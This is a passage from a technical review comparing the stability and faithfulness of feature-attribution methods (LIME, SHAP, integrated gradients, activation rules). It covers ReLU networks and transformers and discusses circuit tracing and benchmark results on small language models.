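The gradient is constant within a region, so it doesn't change until B switches on, when both weights change by 0.2 at once. This jump has a length of about 0.28, however close together the two inputs are. The gradient's maximum sensitivity near this boundary is therefore about 0.28. Its local Lipschitz estimate is at least 1.4 for this pair of inputs and 14 for a pair 0.02 apart, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. A finite estimate reported for gradients partly reflects how close together the inputs in the search were.

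Integrated gradients jumps in this example because, with a baseline of (0, 0), it uses only the weights of the input's own region. With a baseline of (2, 0), B is on along nearly all of the line in both cases, and the score for x1 changes only from −0.31 to −0.30. SHAP with a fixed baseline can't jump, because it uses only the network's outputs, and the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

How often an explanation jumps depends on how many region boundaries lie near real inputs. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* cites an upper limit on the number of regions that grows like k^(dL) for d features and L hidden layers of k neurons. With three features and two layers, doubling the width multiplies this limit by 64. But the limit is a poor guide to how many regions contain data. The clothing networks of Chu and colleagues had so few activation patterns that neighbouring images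 often got identical OpenBox weights, while the credit network had almost one region per record.

Some images also lie so close to a boundary that even the tiny pixel changes in Cong and colleagues' experiments crossed it. These results come from a few modest networks, so we can't infer from them the typical size of regions in larger networks.

### Small changes to images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for barely noticeable changes to a photo that alter the heat map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the method that Deep SHAP adapts. Their attack alters the image in small steps, each in the direction that changes the heat map fastest, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a set limit.

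This attack doesn't work directly on a ReLU network. The network's gradient is constant within a region, so small steps leave the map unchanged and give the attack no direction to follow. The researchers therefore planned the attack on a copy of the network with a smooth approximation of ReLU, then tested the altered images on the original network, where the attacks still succeeded.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random noise changed which pixels scored highest on 512 ImageNet photos that the network classified correctly. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. This measure makes the change look larger than it is, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a typical ImageNet input and neighbouring pixels can easily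 swap places in the ranking. They report that the noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

Deliberate attacks changed the explanations. In one example, the network still classified a photo as a trailer truck, but the heat map moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added LIME and SHAP to the comparison in 2018. Both gave stable scores for a simple linear classifier, but their scores for a two-layer neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On MNIST digits, small amounts of noise barely changed the predicted probability, but the explanations from all seven methods changed, most of all LIME's. The researchers conclude that methods that perturb the input are less stable than gradient-based ones. But for one photo of a dog, a gradient-based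 saliency map also looked remarkably different, even though the probability only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

The local Lipschitz estimate may overstate how much LIME's scores change with the input. If LIME draws new samples for each input, its scores differ even when the change in input has no effect, and dividing that difference by a very small distance between the inputs gives a large estimate. Running LIME several times on the same input would show how much of the change is due to sampling.

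Later work proved when explanations have to be stable. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) shows that SHAP is stable if the model is. Suppose that whenever two inputs are close, the model's outputs differ by at most L times the distance between them:

1. The effect of adding a feature is the difference between two outputs. Each output can change by at most L times the distance, so the effect can change by at most 2L times the distance.
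2. A SHAP score averages such effects, so it has the same limit.
3. With d features, the whole list of scores changes by at most 2√d × L times the distance.

The theorem also covers models that stay within the limit only with high probability. But the guarantee is loose for images, since 2√d is 56 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the local Lipschitz constants of SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, are at most the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the random noise. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features, and doubling σ halves it. In the table above, SmoothGrad's weights change by about 0.02 where the plain gradient changes by 0.2. However, SmoothGrad's weights of 0.41 and −0.59 are not the true weights of any region.

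### New random samples

On the small network at (1, −2), a LIME fit to on/off samples can give different scores from run to run, even though only four different samples are possible. If one run draws only "both features", "x1 only" and "neither", the outputs are 1.5, 0.3 and 0, and a linear model fits them exactly with scores of 0.3 for x1 and 1.2 for x2. If another run draws "x2 only" instead of "x1 only", the scores are 0.5 and 1.0. Using all four samples once gives 0.45 and 1.11.

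*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a paper on uncertainty in LIME, cites a test by Lee and colleagues in which LIME coloured the superpixels of real images differently from run to run. Lee and colleagues proposed combining several runs into one picture.

For averages and regressions, quadrupling the number of samples generally halves the random variation. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but only hides the variation, since another seed would give different scores. Even with unlimited samples, LIME converges to the best linear fit for its kernel and choice of features, which may still describe the network poorly.

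KernelSHAP varies for the same reason when it uses a random subset of the feature sets. Integrated gradients, local linear models and exact SHAP scores with a fixed baseline don't vary between runs.

### Baselines and background data

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. These are the exact SHAP scores for the small network at (1, −2):

| Baseline or background data | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
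|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A higher x1 raises y1 in both comparisons. But the input's value of 1 is above the first baseline and below the second, so changing x1 from its baseline value to 1 raises y1 in the first comparison and lowers it in the second. Both scores are correct for their baselines. The integrated gradients score for x1 also changes sign, from 0.5 to about −0.37.

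The last row uses the marginal version of SHAP, which averages the outputs over background examples. The score for x1 is zero because its effects relative to the two examples cancel, although either example alone would give a nonzero score. If a share p of the background examples is at (2, 0) and the rest are at (0, 0), x1's score is 0.4 − 0.8p, so the user can get any value from −0.4 to 0.4 by choosing the background data.

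Sampling the background data adds random variation. If the full dataset contains the two examples in equal numbers, the standard deviation of x1's score is about 0.13 with a random background of ten examples and 0.04 with a hundred.

Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to every black pixel if the baseline is black, even when those pixels are part of a black cat, and to every white pixel if the baseline is white. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite a 2017 paper by Kindermans and colleagues, which found that most saliency methods are very sensitive to the choice of reference point and that simple transformations of the input can change their results. For example, one network could take temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, with weights adjusted so that their predictions always match. An all-zero baseline would mean 0 °C in the first network and about −18 °C in the second.

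*Deep Model Explainability*, an online textbook chapter, says the baseline matters more than the number of steps and suggests averaging over several baselines. GradientSHAP does this with baselines drawn from a dataset. The result depends less on any single baseline, but the user has to choose the dataset.

### A very large gap in one comparison

Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, compared five attribution methods on a neural network, using datasets of varying complexity. These are the averages over 100 repeated experiments on the first kind of data:

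| Method | Random samples? | Infidelity | Mean sensitivity | Standard deviation of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | no | 0.0035 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepLIFT | no | 0.0040 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | yes | 0.0028 | 142 | 88 |
| LIME | yes | 0.0025 | 922 | 5,260 |
| GradientSHAP | yes | 0.0037 | 21,809 | 41,842 |

By this measure, integrated gradients was about 7,800 times as stable as GradientSHAP. A difference in the scale of the scores probably doesn't explain this, because the two methods have nearly equal infidelity, which here is the squared error in predicting changes in the output. If GradientSHAP's scores were typically thousands of times as large as those of integrated gradients, its infidelity should be far higher, unless the software rescaled the scores first.

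Randomness is a more likely cause, since the three methods that use random samples have the three highest sensitivities. If the measure divides by the size of the input change, even ordinary sampling noise becomes large. If it divides by the size of the original scores, the result is huge when those scores are close to zero.

The standard deviations also suggest that a few extreme runs dominate the averages. For example, one LIME run with a sensitivity of 53,000 and 99 runs at about 400 would produce the mean and standard deviation in the table. Medians would have described a typical run better. On the second kind of data, LIME's mean was 435 with a standard deviation of 545, and the methods ranked in the same order.

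LIME had the second-worst stability but the lowest infidelity on both kinds of data, so it was the most faithful method by this measure. This may not hold elsewhere, because Fluri reports that DeepLIFT had lower infidelity in an application to real data.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods may each be stable and still disagree. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) compared pairs of attribution methods on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, and found disagreements.

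Some disagreements come from comparing different quantities, such as x2's slope of −0.5 and its contribution of 1.0 in the small network. Counting opposite signs would record this as a disagreement, although both numbers are correct. Even when the signs agree, the scores can differ in size, and *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (2024) rescales them before comparing methods. This study uses a simulated electric arc furnace, so the researchers know how strongly each input affects the process and can check the scores against that. However, the test compares explanations with the furnace, so an explanation that describes the network correctly could still fail if the network learned the process badly.

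Other disagreements remain even when two methods use the same baseline and divide up the same total, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Taking more samples won't resolve them, so the user has to decide which comparison answers their question.

### When activation rules change

Each condition in a rule adds a boundary where the rule can stop applying, so rules with fewer conditions and wider support tend to keep applying under more changes in the input. For example, the rule "A on, B off" stops applying when B switches on, while "C on" still applies because it has no condition on B.

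Geng and colleagues show how much coverage can differ between rules, using an ACAS Xu head-on encounter where the network should advise a weak left turn. A rule based on three reference inputs covered 10.61% of the region with this advisory. A rule based on the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons from that rule raised its coverage to 32.43%. About two thirds of the region still needed other rules. Even an input that satisfies a wide rule can lie close to its edge.

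Running a new search for each input can bring back the jump. At (1, −1.1), the solver-based search of Gopinath and colleagues returns "A on, B off". At (1, −0.9), it starts with B on and returns "A on, B on, C on". The explanation changes even though the simpler rule "C on" covers both inputs. To keep explanations stable, a user could store proved rules and check whether one applies before searching for another.

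The same input can also get different rules, because minimal rules are not unique. Both "A on, B off" and "C on" apply at (1, −2) and guarantee class 1, and neither can lose a condition without losing the guarantee. Which one the search returns depends on the order in which it frees the layers. Gopinath and colleagues free the later layers first and get "A on, B off", while freeing the first layer before the second would give "C on". Larger networks may have far more minimal rules. For example, if a class required any five of ten neurons to be on, it would have 252 minimal rules of the same length. *StochCoarsen*, which frees random groups of neurons, could return a different one on each run.

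Rules from decision trees also depend on the training inputs. The five inputs that Gopinath and colleagues use for the small network include two with B off, and both get class 1. A standard tree algorithm, which starts with the split that best separates the classes, would split on B first and produce the rule "B off". Adding (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), which both get class 2, would make A the better first split, and the rule would become "A on, B off".

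Both rules fit the data, but "B off" fails at (−1, 0), where the outputs tie. A solver would find such a counterexample, and the strengthening step would then add "A on". Both trees would therefore lead to the same proved rule. In a layer with many neurons, two trees might start from different neurons and end with different rules that are both correct.

No published study seems to have measured how often retraining the tree or changing the search order produces a different rule. The fraction of inputs on which two rules both apply or both fail to apply would measure their similarity better than the number of neurons they share, because different neurons can describe nearly the same inputs.

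Retraining the whole network makes the comparison even harder, because neuron 4 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 4 in another. Gradient-based scores also change with retraining. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that SmoothGrad removes much of the visible noise from heat maps, but that the results can still vary between training runs.

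### Why stability proves little

A method that always gave the same scores would be useless, but it would get zero, the best possible value, on both stability measures. The rule "C on" comes close to this in the small network. It never changes within class 1, but it gives the user almost no information beyond the prediction.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a method called LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes, simple models whose formulas provide reference scores for judging accuracy. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its scores were the closest to the reference. SHAP was the most stable by the local Lipschitz estimate, while LPI did best on two other stability measures that use only the five most important features.

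A faithful explanation sometimes has to change quickly. The output of the network y = 100 × ReLU(x) − 100 × ReLU(x − 0.01) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.01. With a baseline of −1, where the output is 0, a complete method must give x a score of 0 at the start of this rise and 1 at the end. Every complete method therefore has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 100 here, and a more stable method would give wrong totals.

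Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about their own attacks. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input, both before and after the attack, and the maps differ because that sensitivity differs. The problem may therefore be in the network rather than the method, though this doesn't help a doctor who sees two nearly identical scans with different areas highlighted.

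*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025) proposes testing whether the features and network parameters that strongly affect the predictions also strongly affect the explanations. An explanation that never changes would fail this test on any network whose predictions change.

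## Does the comparison apply to transformers and language models?

In a ReLU network, the activation pattern determines a local linear model, which links the pattern to gradients and integrated gradients. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no exact model of this kind. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients still work on them, and researchers can still look for rules about hidden values, but the scores don't follow from which neurons are on or off.

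A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which applies ordinary neurons to each token's vector separately.

### Why the neurons' states are not enough

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −1 the output is −0.16, so a neuron with a negative sum still affects the next layer. We can record whether z is positive, but this doesn't determine the slope, which is 0.5 just above zero and 1.08 at z = 1.

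Replacing GELU with ReLU wouldn't restore the local linear model, because attention is non-linear too. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output of one attention unit for token i is:

output i = Σj aij V xj, where aij = exp(qi · kj) / Σm exp(qi · km)

Here xj is the vector of token j and V is a matrix of weights. The query qi and the key kj are linear functions of xi and xj, respectively. The attention weights aij are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the input and also multiply it, so the output isn't linear in the input, even though the formula contains no neurons.

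For example, suppose there are two tokens, each represented by a single number that also serves as its query, key and value. The output for the second token is a × x1 + (1 − a) × x2, where a is its attention to the first. With x2 fixed at 1:

| x1 | Attention to token 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.76 |

Equal steps in x1 raise the output by 0.27, 0.73 and 1.03. At x1 = 2, the slope is 0.93. The attention weight accounts for 0.73 of this, and the other 0.20 comes from that weight increasing as x1 rises.

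Normalization is another obstacle. It divides a token's vector by a measure of the vector's size, so doubling every number in the vector leaves the result unchanged, which is impossible for a linear function with non-zero weights.

### Activation rules on a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues tried their rule-learning tool Prophecy on CLIP, a model with one transformer for images and another for text. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the caption that matches it best. It correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 photos of cars and trucks. The researchers used 400 photos it classified correctly and 97 it got wrong to look for rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is correct.

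The rules don't use on and off states. They set thresholds on the output of a normalization step in the 18th layer of the image encoder, which produces 263,168 numbers per photo. Learning the rules took 81 seconds. All of them had 100% precision on the training photos, but not on the test photos:

| Rule predicts | Thresholds | Support in training data | Test precision | Test recall | Share of test photos with this outcome |
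|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is right | 6 | 277 | 66.99% | 69.00% | 67.1% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 21 | 36.36% | 8.16% | 32.9% |

The last column follows from the reported support and recall, which imply 149 test photos, 100 of them classified correctly. The first rule applied to 69 of the 100 correctly classified photos and 34 of the 49 others, or 69% of each group, so it is no more precise than always predicting that CLIP is right. The second rule applied to only 11 test photos and was correct for four of them.

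Gopinath and colleagues also learned separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly classified cars and trucks each had a precision of about 59%, with a recall of 52% for cars and 54% for trucks. Each group makes up a third of the test photos, so these rules did better than chance. But they were less precise than rules that recognized the vehicle without regard to whether CLIP had classified it correctly, which by the same arithmetic would have a precision of 70% for cars and 64% for trucks. The rule for misclassified cars covered five test photos and was right about one of them, and the rule for misclassified trucks covered seven and was right about three.

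The test results give little support for the researchers' claim that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour. With 263,168 numbers per photo and only about 350 training photos, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance.

They report no formal verification of these rules. A solver couldn't use the network alone to prove that CLIP is right about a new photo, because the photo's true label isn't part of the network. A rule that predicts CLIP's answer, rather than whether that answer is correct, would avoid this problem, but the solver would still have to handle attention and normalization.

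### Freezing attention and normalization

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, combines something like an activation pattern with attribution. Because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using its own learned hidden units. They call these units features, whereas the features in LIME and SHAP are parts of the input.

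Each feature uses JumpReLU, which outputs zero if the input is below a threshold and the unchanged input if it is above, so a feature can be exactly zero. Training penalizes activity, so few features are active at once. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

To explain the model's next token for a particular prompt, the method works like this:

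1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the denominators of its normalization steps and the active features.
2. Freeze the attention weights and denominators at these values.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real feed-forward step. The adjusted model now gives exactly the original output.
4. For each active feature s and each later feature t, calculate the contribution as × w. Here as is the activation of s, and w is the total weight of all linear paths from s to t. A path that goes through attention multiplies the frozen attention weight by a fixed matrix.
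5. Do the same for the input tokens, the error terms and the scores of possible next tokens. The results form an attribution graph.
6. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The active features serve as the activation pattern, and step 4 is gradient times input applied to features. Everything between features is now linear, so the contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

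With frozen weights, the attribution is exact for the given input but only approximate for changes to it. In the two-token example, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the frozen weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the contributions are 1.46 and 0.27, which add up to the output of 1.73. If x1 rises to 3, the frozen formula gives 2.46, while the real output is 2.76.

In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features for "DAG". Such a graph describes only one prompt, whereas an activation rule also covers other inputs that activate the same features.

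The *circuit-tracer* library lets other researchers build these graphs for models with trained transcoders and test the graphs by setting features to chosen values.

### How faithful are the graphs?

The error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the exact match in step 3 is not evidence of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps and without error terms. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was at least 80% confident.

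They also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72 (1 means the two orderings are identical). So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change in the adjusted model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew in later layers, especially errors in the size of the effects. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't measure errors from ignoring changes in attention.

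The method has several known gaps:

- *Attention*: the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but can't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt".
- *Error terms*: these have no explanation of their own. For a request for malware written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
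- *Inactive features*: the graph includes only active features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature being off. The researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. An activation rule can state such a condition directly.
- *Narrow features*: none of the features was active on all twelve of a set of prompts that the model completed with "during". A rule based on a single feature could therefore miss many similar cases.

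Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's output, so the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect their interventions only partly capture the underlying mechanisms.

### What is the baseline for a token?

Black can serve as the baseline value for an absent pixel, but there is no obvious baseline value for an absent word. Integrated gradients also follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the points on a line between two token embeddings usually don't correspond to any token.

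*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: all zeros, the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token and the average embedding. It recommends a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as its baseline and applies integrated gradients to hidden representations instead of the input. Scores from these studies therefore measure different things, even for the same text and model.

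Some models have a more natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask token comes to represent missing information. Models that only predict the next token have no such baseline, because they never learn to treat zeros or padding as absence. Even a model with a mask token is normally trained only on masks and real tokens, not on the mixtures of the two that integrated gradients uses.

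### Tests on language models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on six small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models predicted the last word of a story passage (the LAMBADA dataset) in one task and the last word of an English translation from German in the other. For 1,000 passages per task, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct token, where a more negative change is better.

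They used a baseline of zero and 20 steps for integrated gradients. To remove a token, they replaced its embedding with zeros, then repeated the test with padding tokens. Each cell gives the LAMBADA result with zeros, followed by the result with padding:

| Model | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.41 | −1.19 / −1.36 | −1.28 / −1.61 |
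| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.34 | −0.69 / −0.77 | −1.12 / −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.51 | −1.71 / −2.06 | −1.72 / −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.54 | −1.39 / −1.80 | −1.39 / −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 / −0.63 | −0.69 / −0.81 | −1.56 / −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 / −0.25 | −1.50 / −0.51 | −1.70 / −0.51 |

Integrated gradients beat random choice everywhere, but on this task it was never clearly better than gradient times input, which takes a twentieth of the computation. On the Llama models it was worse whether the test replaced tokens with zeros or with padding. On Gemma-3 1B it was far worse with zeros and equal with padding, so that result depends on how the test removes a token. Its one clear win, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, also depended on the replacement. It led with zeros (−1.34 against −1.17), but the two methods were equal with padding.

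Liu and colleagues suggest that the zero baseline is part of the problem. Near the start of the line from the baseline to the input, all the embeddings are close to zero, and the model's attention behaves abnormally.

Their own methods include Fisher Scope, which identifies the tokens that most change the probabilities of all next tokens, not just the correct one. This is useful when many next words would be acceptable, as in translation. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best of their three methods was significantly better than the best established method. The margins were mostly small, and choosing the best of three on the same data slightly favours the new methods.

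*GrAInS* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. It uses attribution to pick influential tokens for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Integrated gradients gave the most reliable scores of the gradient-based methods it tested, on both language and vision-language models. Both results could be right, because picking tokens for steering is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them.

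*ICE* (2026), a broader test, suggests caution with gradients in general. It covered gradient and attention scores on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the scores did worse than random when the test deleted the highest-scoring words. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. On three of the models, the explanations' agreement with human judgements had practically no correlation with their faithfulness.

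None of this shows whether activation rules would do better than LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. Gopinath and colleagues don't compare their CLIP rules with those methods, and neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues test activation rules against them.

### The cost of repeated model calls

SHAP needs many model runs, which is a bigger problem for a language model than for a small classifier. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that classified rows of financial tables. Explaining one loan record with 21 features took about 440 model runs. The study compares the models' own explanations of their answers against the SHAP scores as a reference, so it doesn't test whether SHAP is faithful.

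*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers. It used 200 sets of adjectives for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model. Including follow-up experiments, it made about 1.4 million calls across five models. Two hundred samples are few for estimating 100 scores, and the paper reports that its estimates are noisier for adjectives with middling effects. The follow-ups drew 100 samples for only five adjectives, which have 32 possible sets, so exact scores would have needed fewer calls if the model's answers didn't vary between runs.

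Grouping the text into larger parts makes exact scores practical to compute. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains a language model's risk scores for company filings and treats each section as one feature. An average filing has about five risk sections, so 32 model calls are enough. But these sections total 13.5 pages, and the scores don't show which sentences mattered. *llmSHAP* (2025) instead tests approximations, such as a sliding window of three features, by comparing their scores with exact Shapley values.

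Circuit tracing differs in that most of the computation comes before the first explanation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For a transcoder with 5 million features and a model with 9 billion parameters, they estimate about 3,844 hours. Once the transcoder is trained, the computation for each graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.
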